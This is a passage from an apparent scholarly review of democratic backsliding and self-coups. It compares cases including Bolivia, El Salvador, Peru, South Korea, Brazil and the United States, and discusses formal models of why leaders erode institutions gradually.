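Orbán and Bukele both had two-thirds majorities in single-chamber legislatures, but Orbán took about three years to neutralize his country's constitutional judges, while Bukele's party took one evening. The amendment rules may explain part of the difference. Orbán could rewrite the constitution immediately and then gain control of the court through gradual appointments. Bukele's party would have needed the next elected legislature to approve any amendment, and the judges could have obstructed the party for the three years until then. Maduro broke the rules most openly after he lost control of the legislature. Leaders may break the rules openly when they face a check they cannot lawfully remove in time. If so, the absence of such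 a break would indicate that a leader faced few obstacles, not that he showed restraint. Three countries are too few to establish this pattern, but they make it worth testing.

### Bolivia to 2019

Evo Morales became president of Bolivia in 2006 and, like Chávez and Correa, secured a new constitution in his first term. He was less successful than they were at concentrating power in the presidency. Opponents used elections, lawsuits and mostly peaceful protest against him for years. In a February 2016 referendum, they defeated his bid to be allowed to run for a fourth term.

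Morales's party then asked Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal to set aside the presidential term limit. In November 2017 the judges agreed, reasoning that a ban on running violated international human rights commitments. Because the ruling came from the competent court, Morales's defenders could call his candidacy lawful, but it also overrode the referendum in which voters had chosen to keep the limit.

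Morales needed at least 40 percent of the vote and a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff in October 2019. On election night, officials stopped publishing the quick count when his lead was below eight points. When they resumed the next day, his lead had passed ten points, and the final official figures gave him 47 percent and a lead of about ten and a half. Protests spread, and police units mutinied. On 10 November, the Organization of American States said that its auditors had found serious irregularities, and Morales offered a new election. The head of the armed forces publicly suggested that he resign. Morales resigned the same day and soon left the country.

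On one reading, Evo Morales's fall in Bolivia in 2019 was a democratic uprising against a president who had ignored a referendum and then cheated in an election. Auditors reported hidden computer servers and forged signatures on tally sheets. The army advised Morales to resign but did not take power. The officials next in line had resigned, so Jeanine Áñez, the Senate's second vice-president, took over, and the Constitutional Tribunal endorsed the succession. On this reading, the police who mutinied look like officials refusing to help an incumbent stay in office unlawfully.

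The other reading is that Morales's removal was a coup. Researchers at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington argued that his late gain was predictable because the last votes to arrive came from areas that favoured him. He had already offered a new election when the general suggested he resign, and with the police in mutiny he could hardly treat that as mere advice. Áñez took office in a legislative session without a quorum. Her government exempted soldiers who put down protests from criminal liability, and more than thirty people died in the unrest during those weeks. Bolivian courts have not settled whether it was a coup. One sentenced Áñez to ten years in prison in 2022, but the Supreme Court annulled the sentence on procedural grounds in 2025.

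Much of the evidence for each reading can be true at once. Officials could have tampered with the count in an election that Morales was winning anyway, and soldiers could have unlawfully forced out a president who had no right to run. It is fairly clear that the police's refusal to obey Morales was decisive. His control of the courts had put him on the ballot, but it could not keep him in office without their support.

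Cleary and Öztürk finished their article while Áñez was still postponing the election, and they thought a return to democratic institutions in late 2020 was unlikely. Bolivia held the election that October, and Luis Arce, the candidate of Morales's party, won with 55 percent of the vote and took office.

### Seven cases compared

The table adds three countries to the four above. Several entries are judgments on which reasonable observers differ.

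| Country | Legal break? | Test of obedience? | Best candidate for a rupture | Had earlier steps settled it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | No open one | None | Fourth Amendment, March 2013 | Mostly, through appointments | Voters replaced the government in 2026 |
| Venezuela | Yes, in 2017 | Protests of 2017; most forces obeyed Maduro | Suspension of the recall, October 2016 | Partly, through the courts | Autocracy |
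| El Salvador | Probably, in 2021 | Police backed the new judges | Removal of the judges, 1 May 2021 | No | Re-election in 2024; no term limits since 2025 |
| Bolivia | Disputed, in both 2017 and 2019 | Police mutinied and the army turned on Morales | Morales's resignation, 10 November 2019 | No | An election in 2020, which his party won |
| Turkey | By coup plotters, in 2016 | Most forces resisted the coup | Emergency purges from July 2016 | Partly, through the courts since 2010 | A presidential system; the opposition still won major cities |
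| Nicaragua | Disputed; judges lifted a ban on re-election | Police and armed allies crushed the protests of 2018 | Repression of 2018 | Yes, Ortega already controlled the state | Increasingly closed autocracy |
| Tunisia | Yes, in 2021 | The army backed Saied; judges objected in vain | Closure of parliament, July 2021 | Hardly at all | A new constitution and autocracy |

The break with democracy was clearest in El Salvador and Tunisia, where the leader acted early in his tenure. In countries where erosion had gone on for a decade or more, such as Venezuela and Nicaragua, the worst violence came after the leader had taken control of the courts and the electoral authorities, so violence is a poor guide to when the break occurred.

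### How the opposition's choices affect the outcome

Cleary and Öztürk think accounts of these cases give too much credit to the leaders. They compare Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, and distinguish three outcomes: the incumbent consolidates authoritarian rule, is removed unconstitutionally, or leaves through normal procedures and democracy survives.

In their account, opposition behaviour is *moderate* when it aims to block a particular measure and win the next election, and *radical* when it aims to force the leader out before then by non-electoral means. The goal matters more than the method, so a lawsuit against a decree is moderate, but a lawsuit to ban the governing party is radical.

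According to this argument, nobody knows at first how far the leader intends to go, so most opponents wait for the next election. Each successful encroachment weakens them, and a second heavy defeat makes waiting another full term look hopeless. Some then turn to radical methods. If these fail, the leader gains public sympathy and a pretext for further measures. If they succeed, the ouster itself damages democratic institutions.

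In Turkey, after the governing party, the AKP, won re-election in 2007, the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban it and its leaders from politics. The court came close to banning the party but only cut its public funding. In 2010, amid rumours of a second attempt to ban it, the AKP put a reform of the judiciary to a referendum. Many liberals and European officials supported the reform because they thought the judges had overreached. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan later used his influence over the courts to prosecute opponents. A failed military coup in July 2016 helped the government even more. It dismissed about 100,000 officials under a state of emergency and, the following April, narrowly won a referendum to create a powerful presidency.

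Ecuador is a contrasting case. When a crowd at the 2015 protests chanted for President Rafael Correa to go, the mayor of Guayaquil, Jaime Nebot, told them they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa could not portray such protests as a coup plot. He did not run in 2017, and his chosen successor turned against him and restored term limits.

However, opponents may turn radical because they rightly see that the leader is about to close off elections, in which case radicalism and breakdown share a cause. Cleary and Öztürk partly accept this, since their own theory predicts radicalism when waiting looks hopeless. They reply that opponents in similar positions chose differently and that the Ecuadorian opposition stayed moderate even as it grew stronger, but five cases are too few to settle the question.

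Turkey's 2016 coup attempt is a poor example of opposition strategy. The plotters had ties to the Gülen movement, a religious network that had been allied with Erdoğan for most of a decade. The opposition parties condemned the coup on the night it happened, and more restraint on their part would not have prevented it.

Hungary and El Salvador, which fall outside the study's sample, offer conflicting evidence about moderate opposition. Hungarian opponents kept contesting elections that they knew were tilted, and eventually won one. Salvadoran opponents were moderate too, but with only 20 of the 84 legislators on 1 May 2021, they had no parliamentary means of protecting the judges. Venezuela's 2016 recall effort is a further complication because it sought to end a presidency early, but through a lawful election. The opposition had returned to moderate methods by then, and Maduro's officials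 blocked the recall. Moderation gives an opposition more time, but that time is much less useful once the incumbent controls the bodies that schedule the next vote.

### Four pathways, and a country led by its Congress

Riedl and colleagues introduced a larger comparison of fifteen countries in 2025, and sorted them by the institution through which backsliding begins.

In *legislative capture*, a leader with a disciplined majority passes laws that weaken courts, media and rivals. Six of the fifteen cases are classified this way: Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia and Turkey. In *plebiscitary override*, a popular president without a majority uses referendums to bypass the legislature, as Chávez and Correa did. An *executive power grab* bypasses both the legislature and the voters. Tunisia is the extreme case, and the category also includes the failed attempts in Brazil and Malawi. In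 *elite collusion*, politicians from several parties divide offices and protect one another from prosecution. Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia and Nicaragua started this way, and in Nicaragua the bargain allowed Daniel Ortega to win the presidency with 38 percent of the vote and later to dominate his partners.

The scheme is useful mainly for identifying which routes remain open to the opposition. A leader who rules through a captured legislature still needs to win a majority in elections, which leaves the opposition one way back to power, as in Hungary. Orbán's defeat fits less well with the estimate that the options for resistance narrow at around one decade, since he lost in his sixteenth consecutive year in office. The pathways also overlap. Chávez began with a referendum and later captured the legislature, while Saied seized power and then held a referendum to ratify it. El Salvador, which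 is not among the fifteen cases, would count as legislative capture, though it happened as fast as a power grab.

Peru is harder to classify because Congress has done most of the damage to its democracy since 2016, while its presidents have been weak and most have served only briefly. The constitution lets two-thirds of Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase that legislators have stretched to cover almost any serious accusation. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned in 2018 to avoid such a vote, and Congress used the clause to remove Martín Vizcarra in 2020 and Dina Boluarte in 2025. Congress also chose six of the seven members of the Constitutional Tribunal in 2022, dismissed members of the board that appoints and disciplines judges, and narrowed the law on organized crime while many legislators were under investigation.

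As in the other cases, legislators acted through votes and captured a court, and each measure had a legal form. But no leader was accumulating power. The coalition's members, from left and right, shared an interest in avoiding prosecution and could replace a president who became inconvenient. Even elite collusion fits only in part, because Riedl and colleagues treat it chiefly as an arrangement that can open the way to a dominant executive.

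The definition of a rupture also fits Peru poorly, because it refers to checks on "the ruler" and Peru has had no single ruler to check. Vizcarra moved to close Congress in 2019, in a dissolution that the Constitutional Tribunal later upheld, and Pedro Castillo moved to close it in 2022. Both presidents were acting against the institution responsible for most of the erosion. A researcher who looks only for ambitious executives would record those two moves and miss the longer process around them. Executive aggrandizement may still be the most common form of backsliding, but elected officials can also dismantle democratic checks from within in other ways.

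### What chosen cases cannot show

None of these comparisons shows how often erosion ends in a rupture. Riedl and colleagues deliberately picked five countries that had at least partly recovered, five with weakened democracies and five that had become autocracies, so the even split does not reflect how common each outcome is. Several of the weakened democracies recovered or collapsed during the project, which suggests that half-eroded democracies are seldom stable, but this evidence comes from only five countries.

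Published histories are also biased toward famous cases. If 40 of every 100 gradual erosions included a rupture, and writers were three times as likely to study those as the rest, two-thirds of the published histories would contain a rupture. Governments that weakened a few institutions and lost the next election attract little attention, and Laebens found that most attempts at incumbent takeover end short of breakdown. The two comparisons also do not independently confirm each other, since three of Cleary and Öztürk's five countries are among the fifteen.

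A single case can still refute a universal claim. Hungary shows that years of erosion need not end in a rupture and that voters can still remove the government responsible, while El Salvador shows that a legislature can carry out a rupture by an ordinary vote. To learn how common either pattern is, and whether prior erosion makes a sudden seizure more likely to succeed, researchers need lists that include failed attempts.

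## Self-coup attempts and whether earlier erosion helped them

A president who closes a legislature or overturns an election needs judges who won't rule against the move, legislators who won't resist it and soldiers who will carry out orders. If years of executive aggrandizement have already replaced or intimidated these people, the final seizure of power should meet less resistance. The claim therefore implies that self-coups succeed more often where courts, legislature, media and security forces are already weak.

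Self-coups have succeeded more often under dictatorships than in democracies, which suggests that weak checks help a leader who attempts one. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze 2022) identified 31 self-coups between 1951 and 2021. Under dictatorships, 18 of 21 succeeded. In democracies, 4 of 9 did. Two of the seven attempts under presidents succeeded, as did both of those under parliamentary governments. Chance alone would produce a gap between dictatorships and democracies at least that large about 3 percent of the time. But many of the dictators had never faced an independent court, so they had nothing to erode. Testing whether a democracy's slow decline also helps a self-coup succeed requires comparing attempts within democracies.

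### Two failures and a success in Latin America

Alberto Fujimori had been president of Peru for less than two years when he closed Congress on 5 April 1992. His party held only a handful of seats, and Congress had resisted decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think he could have built a coalition but did not want to. The army secured the takeover overnight, and tanks surrounded the Congress building and kept members out. Polls soon afterwards put public approval at around 80 percent, which TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* attributes partly to the state's failure to contain the Shining Path insurgency. Fujimori purged the courts only after the seizure, and a new congress with a majority of his supporters replaced the old one within nine months.

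Jorge Serrano attempted a similar self-coup in Guatemala on 25 May 1993, when he was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. He suspended parts of the constitution and dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court, but the Constitutional Court declared his decree void, newspapers defied his censors, and business groups joined unions in opposing him. The army went along at first but then withdrew its support. Serrano had little public backing, and he lost office after a week.

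Pedro Castillo's attempted self-coup in Peru lasted about two hours. On 7 December 2022, shortly before Congress was due to debate his removal for the third time, he announced on television that he was dissolving it. About 30 percent of Peruvians approved of him, though far fewer approved of Congress. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him. Congress met anyway and removed him by 101 votes to 6. His opponents may not have had the 87 votes they needed until he made the speech.

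None of these presidents had spent years weakening the checks on his power, so earlier erosion by the leader cannot explain why only Fujimori succeeded. Fujimori had the support of both the public and the army, while Serrano and Castillo ended up with neither, which makes it hard to separate the effects of public and military support. Peru's institutions had been eroding for six years before Castillo's attempt in 2022, but Congress had led that erosion and had chosen most of the Constitutional Tribunal. Because erosion helps whoever controls the weakened institutions, it helped Castillo's opponents rather than him.

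### South Korea on 3 December 2024

Researchers disagree about how far South Korean democracy had eroded before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* describes a stable and consolidated democracy, while GIGA (2025), a German research institute, describes years of backsliding. GIGA reports that Yoon used prosecutors against opponents and critical media, and gave alumni of his old high school key posts in the army, police and intelligence service. But he never controlled the legislature, where the opposition had won a landslide in April 2024.

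According to GIGA, planning began as early as March 2024, and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, met secretly with the commanders of several elite units during the year. CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* (2024) reports that Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:30 p.m. A decree by the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law command announces decree banning political activities* (2024). The ban was crucial to the plan because the constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it.

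Soldiers secured the election commission's buildings, while others had orders to arrest politicians, including the leader of Yoon's own party. Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter but arrived late. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed himself rushing to the building and called on citizens to defend it, and a crowd gathered while staff barricaded the doors. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party, but the other 172 were more than the 151 needed for a majority. Yoon complied at 4:30 a.m.

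GIGA found that some troops refused orders or stalled on purpose, while significant parts of the deployed units complied. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon phoned and told him to have legislators dragged out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. Choosing loyal commanders had helped Yoon get soldiers to the building, but it did not make the soldiers willing to use force against legislators and civilians in front of cameras. GIGA concluded that a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

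Appointing loyalists in advance can make a seizure of power easier to order, but his appointments may also have warned his opponents. From July 2024, opposition legislators publicly asked whether his choices for defence minister and military commands were preparations for martial law. That suspicion may help explain why so many of them reached the chamber in time.

Obedience came into question again after the Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. His security service blocked the first attempt to arrest him, and investigators detained him only on 15 January 2025. On 4 April the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports.

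The criminal cases continue. By early December 2026, courts had issued three main judgments against him:

- **Insurrection.** In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. The presiding judge found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly for a significant period, according to Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)).
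- **Obstruction and related charges.** In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term, the first final ruling in the martial law cases. The charges included bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using guards to resist arrest, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).
- **Drone flights.** On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut a 30-year sentence to 23 years. Yoon had stood trial for sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

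The trial court also sentenced Kim to 30 years for his part in the insurrection. Former prime minister Han Duck-soo received 15 years, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026).

### Brazil after the 2022 election

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2022 with 49.1 percent of the vote. He had attacked the voting system for years and brought thousands of military officers into civilian posts, and in 2021 he had replaced the defence minister and the heads of all three armed services. But he had named only two of the Supreme Court's eleven judges.

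The commanders of the army and air force later told police that Bolsonaro and his defence minister had shown them drafts of a decree in December 2022 that would have allowed him to set aside the election result. Both said they had refused. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, but Garnier denied this. All three had reached their posts under Bolsonaro, so choosing the commanders does not guarantee a president their support.

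*Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) cites reports that US pressure was decisive in persuading the generals to refuse. If so, fear of losing a foreign partner may have mattered more to them than respect for the constitution, and they might have answered differently under another US government.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and many called for the army to intervene. It did not, and police cleared the buildings that day.

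In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of leading the plot and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison (The Rio Times' *Brazil Lawmaker Sees Deal in Bolsonaro Law* (2026)). Congress then passed a law that could shorten the sentence, and overrode Lula's veto in April 2026. Courts had added together the penalties for attempting a coup and for violently abolishing the democratic order. Under the new law, when both crimes arise from the same facts, a judge would apply only the heavier penalty, increased by a sixth to a half (The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Sets Vote on Riot Sentence Law* (2026)).

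Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the law in May 2026 until the full court could rule on it. The judges are voting online from 4 to 15 December, according to *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (Silva, 2026). Vilanova (2026), in *STF deve validar Lei da Dosimetria, que pode reduzir pena de Bolsonaro*, expects them to uphold it. Upholding the law would not overturn Bolsonaro's conviction, and the court has not said how much the law would shorten his sentence.

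### The United States in January 2021

Datasets classify January 2021 differently because some require a suspended constitution or a new autocratic regime, and because researchers disagree about whether the event is the storming of the US Capitol or President Trump's wider effort to overturn the election. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the attack as a self-coup attempt because they think Trump instigated an illegal and coercive effort to stop Congress from certifying his defeat. The political scientist Aurel Croissant similarly sees an attempt to prevent another branch from doing its constitutional duty as the essential feature of events in both Seoul and Washington, in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025).

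The definition of the event affects which refusals appear decisive. If the event is the storming of the Capitol, the security forces matter most. After delays, the army authorized the National Guard to clear the building, and Congress certified the result that night. If the event includes the longer campaign to reverse the election, civilian refusals also count, because they had already defeated much of that campaign. Courts rejected the fraud claims dozens of times, state officials would not change their counts, and Vice President Mike Pence would not set aside electoral votes.

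Pion-Berlin and colleagues code the US military as not supporting the attempt. They trace its caution to June 2020, when General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, walked with Trump through a square that police had just cleared of protesters. Milley apologized publicly and later took care to keep the forces out of politics. Trump never directly ordered soldiers to stop the count. The closest he came was telling the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. Unlike Brazil's commanders, American officers did not have to reject a proposed decree.

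### Which factor separates success from failure

The table adds two attempts by leaders who had long dominated their countries' institutions. One is Maduro's constituent assembly in Venezuela, described in the case histories above. The other is Yahya Jammeh's rejection of his election defeat in Gambia in December 2016, after 22 years in power. Several entries, particularly those on erosion and public support, are rough judgments.

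| Attempt | Earlier erosion favouring the leader | Public support | Military compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | Little | High | Full | Succeeded overnight |
| Guatemala 1993 | Little | Low | Brief, then withdrawn | Failed in a week |
| Gambia 2016–17 | Extensive | Had just lost an election | Army did not fight for him | Failed in about six weeks, under threat from regional troops |
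| Venezuela 2017 | Extensive | Low | High, with scattered mutinies | Succeeded within months |
| United States 2020–21 | Partial | Strong in his own party | None | Failed; Trump left office on schedule |
| Peru 2022 | Little; Congress had gained control | Low | None | Failed in about two hours |
| Brazil 2022 | Partial | Nearly half the vote | Two of three commanders reportedly refused | Plot never carried out |
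| South Korea 2024 | Partial | Low | Commanders obeyed; many soldiers stalled | Failed in six hours |

Military compliance best distinguishes the successful attempts from the failed ones. Maduro succeeded with little public support because the armed forces stayed loyal, while Bolsonaro could not proceed without them despite winning almost half the vote. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from nine cases in at least minimally democratic countries. The three clear successes they name, in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, all had military backing, but only one of the six failures did, in El Salvador. (Their regime totals imply a fourth success, so the coding is not exact.) If military backing made no difference, a pattern this lopsided would appear about 5 percent of the time.

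Failure may also cause some of the loss of military support, because officers watch who is winning. Pion-Berlin and colleagues themselves report that Ecuador's army abandoned President Lucio Gutiérrez in 2005 after Congress had voted to depose him. Coding that case as "no military support" records the army's final position, which the failure helped produce. In Asia Times, Chin and Wright treat early military support as helpful but not always decisive, and find that most failures involve defections by party leaders as well as officers. Yoon was unusual in attempting a self-coup without first securing the support of his own party's leaders.

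South Korea also shows that compliance can vary within the same chain of command. Generals may agree to a plan that captains carry out slowly. The outcome that night depended on whether soldiers could stop the Assembly from voting. Fujimori's tanks kept legislators out, while Yoon's troops arrived too late to do so.

### Where the erosion claim fails

Earlier erosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-coup to succeed. Fujimori succeeded with little of it, as did Kais Saied in Tunisia in 2021. Jammeh had more control over his country's institutions than any other leader in the table except perhaps Maduro, yet he had to leave. A leader who has captured the courts can get an order declared lawful, but still needs people to carry it out. Evo Morales had friendly courts in Bolivia, and the police still mutinied in 2019.

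El Salvador offers a closer comparison because the president and the army stayed the same. When Nayib Bukele took soldiers into the legislature in February 2020, he had the army's support but few legislators, and he backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Fifteen months later, his party's new majority removed the constitutional judges. This supports the idea that weaker checks make a seizure much easier, but the checks had weakened mainly because voters had given his party that majority.

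Eroding the armed forces may not work as the claim suggests either. Grewal argues that powerful, politicized armies are more likely to stage their own coups, while weaker and apolitical ones are more likely to help a president with a self-coup. A neglected army has more to gain from promotions and cabinet posts, and officers trained to stay out of politics may regard refusing a president's order as a political act. On this account, a leader may find a professional army easier to use than one accustomed to bargaining with politicians. Peru fits poorly, since its army had governed from 1968 to 1980 and still backed Fujimori. But the argument shows why "weakened security forces" is too vague a condition, since weak oversight of the army, loyal commanders and an army with little independent power could affect obedience differently.

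A more defensible claim is that earlier erosion removes particular obstacles to a self-coup. In Venezuela, a friendly court and electoral council had already blocked the recall vote, so the security forces only had to contain protests. In Guatemala, a court that Serrano did not control gave wavering officers a legal reason to abandon him. These mechanisms are plausible, but eight hand-picked attempts cannot show how much they affect the chance of success.

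### Leaders who never need to strike

Leaders choose whether to attempt a self-coup, so the attempts are a biased sample. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that the rarity and high success rate of ordinary coups are signs that plotters also weigh their chances before acting.

A president who has packed the courts may get another term through a friendly ruling, without needing troops. A president who still attempts a self-coup after packing the courts has usually met an obstacle that the packing did not remove, such as a lost election. Many leaders who attempt self-coups are already in difficulty. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that every attempt they compared stemmed from legislative or electoral trouble or from obstruction by a high court.

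A hypothetical example shows how this can hide a real effect. Suppose that 50 presidents have eroded the checks on their power and 50 have not. If all of them attempted a self-coup, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second would succeed, so erosion doubles the chance of success. But 40 presidents in the first group get what they want through the courts. Only the 10 in the most trouble attempt a self-coup, and 4 succeed. In the second group, only the 10 with the best prospects try, and 6 succeed. A researcher who sees only these 20 attempts finds a success rate of 40 percent with erosion and 60 percent without it, and concludes that erosion makes self-coups harder.

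Leaving out abandoned plans creates a further bias. The Cline Center first listed an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. A study limited to attempts would now exclude this case, although it is one of the clearest examples of military refusal. If commanders often refuse before anything happens in public, lists of attempts understate how much their refusal matters.

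Differences in how the studies define and select cases may also explain why Chin and Wright find that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues find that fewer than half do. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only cases that involve coercion or the threat of it. Leaders who can interfere with an election through officials they already control have less need for soldiers, so their list may contain more leaders who lacked that control.

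A better test would start with moments that leaders do not choose, such as the end of a final term, and record what every leader did next. Little and Meng's count of leaders reaching their term limits is close to this test. Only leaders in authoritarian or hybrid regimes tried to stay on, which suggests that weak checks encourage attempts, yet more than four in ten of those attempts failed. To separate the effect of erosion from the effect of checks that had long been weak, researchers would also need to record how far each leader had weakened the courts and media beforehand, who had appointed the commanders, and whether anyone had privately refused an order.

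## Formal models of why leaders erode first and when they strike

Lists of self-coup attempts leave out leaders who considered one and decided against it. Formal models help researchers reason about that decision. The modeller specifies the actors and what each wants, knows and can do, then works out mathematically how they would behave. This shows which outcomes follow from those incentives, but not how often they occur, since real countries may not meet the model's assumptions.

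*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten recent models and fits them into one framework. A leader proposes a change that weakens democracy, and a restrainer, such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to oppose it. The restrainer loses something by opposing the change and only sometimes stops it. Voters then decide whether to keep supporting the leader.

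Even this simple frame suggests a reason to proceed in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restrainer loses 10 if a change goes through, and that opposing it uses up 0.5 and works 30 percent of the time. Opposing prevents an average loss of 3, which is more than 0.5, so the restrainer opposes the change. If the leader splits it into ten steps that each take 1 from the restrainer, opposing any one of them prevents an average loss of only 0.3, which is less than 0.5. A restrainer who considers each step separately lets all ten pass. One who foresaw the later steps would resist sooner, so a good model has to explain why people who can look ahead still give way.

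The explanations sometimes have opposite implications. In one model that Grillo and colleagues review, charismatic leaders are the most dangerous because their own parties will not risk removing a likely winner. In others, leaders with poor electoral prospects are also dangerous. Grillo and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to whether voters or other politicians restrain the leader. They also distinguish models in which the leader gains a firmer hold on office from those in which the leader gains wider powers.

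### Citizens who see the erosion

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask why citizens fail to stop a series of steps that will eventually make their government almost impossible to remove. The players are an incumbent, the citizens (who act as a single voter) and a challenger, whose views can change from round to round. In each round, the incumbent chooses whether to tilt the rules. The incumbent's chance of staying in office after losing the citizens' support starts at zero, rises with each tilt and never falls.

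Citizens then choose whether to support the incumbent. They can see the tilting and the current challenger's views but do not know who later challengers will be. They value democracy only because it lets them choose better leaders.

Suppose the citizens' preferred policy is at 0 on a line, and their loss each round is the square of the actual policy's distance from 0. Their loss is 0.09 under an incumbent at 0.3, 0 under a moderate challenger at 0, and 1 under an extremist at −1. When the challenger is an extremist, keeping the incumbent reduces their loss by 0.91 in that round. The incumbent's tilting of elections makes it harder to bring in a moderate later, but a moderate would reduce their loss by only 0.09 a round, so they knowingly accept the erosion.

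If the incumbent is at 0.9, the loss is 0.81 a round. Citizens now have much more to lose from entrenchment, and they may reject the incumbent even when the challenger is an extremist. Tilting then becomes the incumbent's only way to stay in office. In a working paper first posted under almost the same title, Luo and Przeworski (2019) call the path of consent "populism" and the path of unconditional opposition "polarization". Democracy survives between the two, where citizens are willing to punish tilting and that threat deters the incumbent. Even there, citizens must allow more appealing incumbents some extra security in office.

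The model contains continued drift but no final seizure. The incumbent's chance of surviving rejection can rise almost to certainty, but the model doesn't specify how the incumbent survives. It would represent a biased electoral commission and soldiers at the counting centre by the same probability, so it could not show whether a rupture had occurred. The model is consistent with Przeworski's view, as reported in The Common Reader's *How Democracies End*, that backsliding shows no single moment of rupture, but it cannot test that view.

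### Citizens who cannot tell what the leader wants

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) study citizens who oppose authoritarianism but don't know whether their government favours it. The incumbent knows whether they are an ideologue, who wants a large change in policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants the same change and also wants power for its own sake.

The incumbent first chooses the size of an institutional reform, from 0 to 1. A larger reform permits a larger change in policy. Citizens see the reform and then either re-elect the incumbent or choose a challenger who would leave policy at 0. Let *r* be the size of the reform, *b* the policy change citizens want, and *a* the probability they assign to a closet autocrat. With the payoffs in Grillo and colleagues' summary, and if both types propose the same reform, citizens re-elect the incumbent when:

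*r* ≤ 2*b* / (1 + *a*)

If *b* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.2, citizens tolerate a reform of up to about 0.67. If their suspicion, *a*, rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 0.5. In the most interesting equilibrium, both types of incumbent propose the largest reform that citizens will accept, so citizens learn nothing about the incumbent's aims from the proposal. When *a* is 0.2 and the reform is 0.67, citizens expect to lose 0.16, the same as under the challenger. Their actual loss is 0.07 if the incumbent is an ideologue and 0.52 if the incumbent is an autocrat.

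This model comes closer to describing a delayed strike, because the reform may permit later actions that violate the rule of law. But the autocrat in the model cannot fail and does not need soldiers or officials to comply, so their obedience is never tested.

Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports the model. Another Polish experiment, reported in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, suggests a complication, because participants judged reforms of checks and balances benign when their own party proposed them and malicious when the other side did. If supporters put *a* at 0.1 and opponents put it at 0.7, their limits are 0.73 and 0.47. A reform of 0.6 would then reassure supporters and alarm opponents.

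People who defend democracy professionally face the same uncertainty, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that they often disagree about whether a threat exists.

Voters may also tolerate erosion even when they understand what the leader is doing, because they consider it legitimate. Grillo and colleagues describe US survey experiments in which a governor improperly appointed a judge. Many respondents deferred to governors with majority support, even those from the opposing party.

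### A court that gives way without being captured

In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020) replace the voters with an independent court. In each round, the executive and the court observe current conditions, which range from calm to a severe emergency. The executive then claims a level of authority between 0 and 1. The court either upholds the claim, which makes that authority permanent, or strikes it down, which keeps authority at its previous level forever.

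The executive always wants more authority. The court prefers the executive to have limited authority in normal times and more in an emergency, but it doesn't know what the future will bring. The court's loss is the square of the difference between the executive's actual authority and the level the court considers appropriate.

Suppose the court prefers executive authority of 0.30 in normal times, and the executive already has that much. If the executive claims 0.31 and the court allows it, the court loses only 0.0001 in the current round. Striking the claim down would leave the executive with 0.30 in every future emergency. If an emergency raised the court's preferred level by 1.2, the court would lose 1.44 with authority stuck at 0.30, compared with 0.25 if the executive had full authority. Even a small chance of such an emergency outweighs 0.0001, and if the chance were smaller still, the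 executive could claim less.

In every equilibrium of the model, the court will always accept some additional claim. The executive claims no more than the court will accept, so the court never strikes anything down, and authority eventually reaches 1. A record without adverse rulings is therefore weak evidence that a court is captured. Howell and colleagues also find that an outgoing judge becomes stricter if their successor will be more permissive, so court-packing can slow an executive down before it helps.

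Elections do not reliably stop a leader from accumulating authority in this model. If power alternates between two rivals, the incumbent has a reason to leave some authority unclaimed, because the successor would inherit it. But authority still grows without limit unless the incumbent is likely enough to lose. In the published version, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) more cautiously call the accumulation "often persistent."

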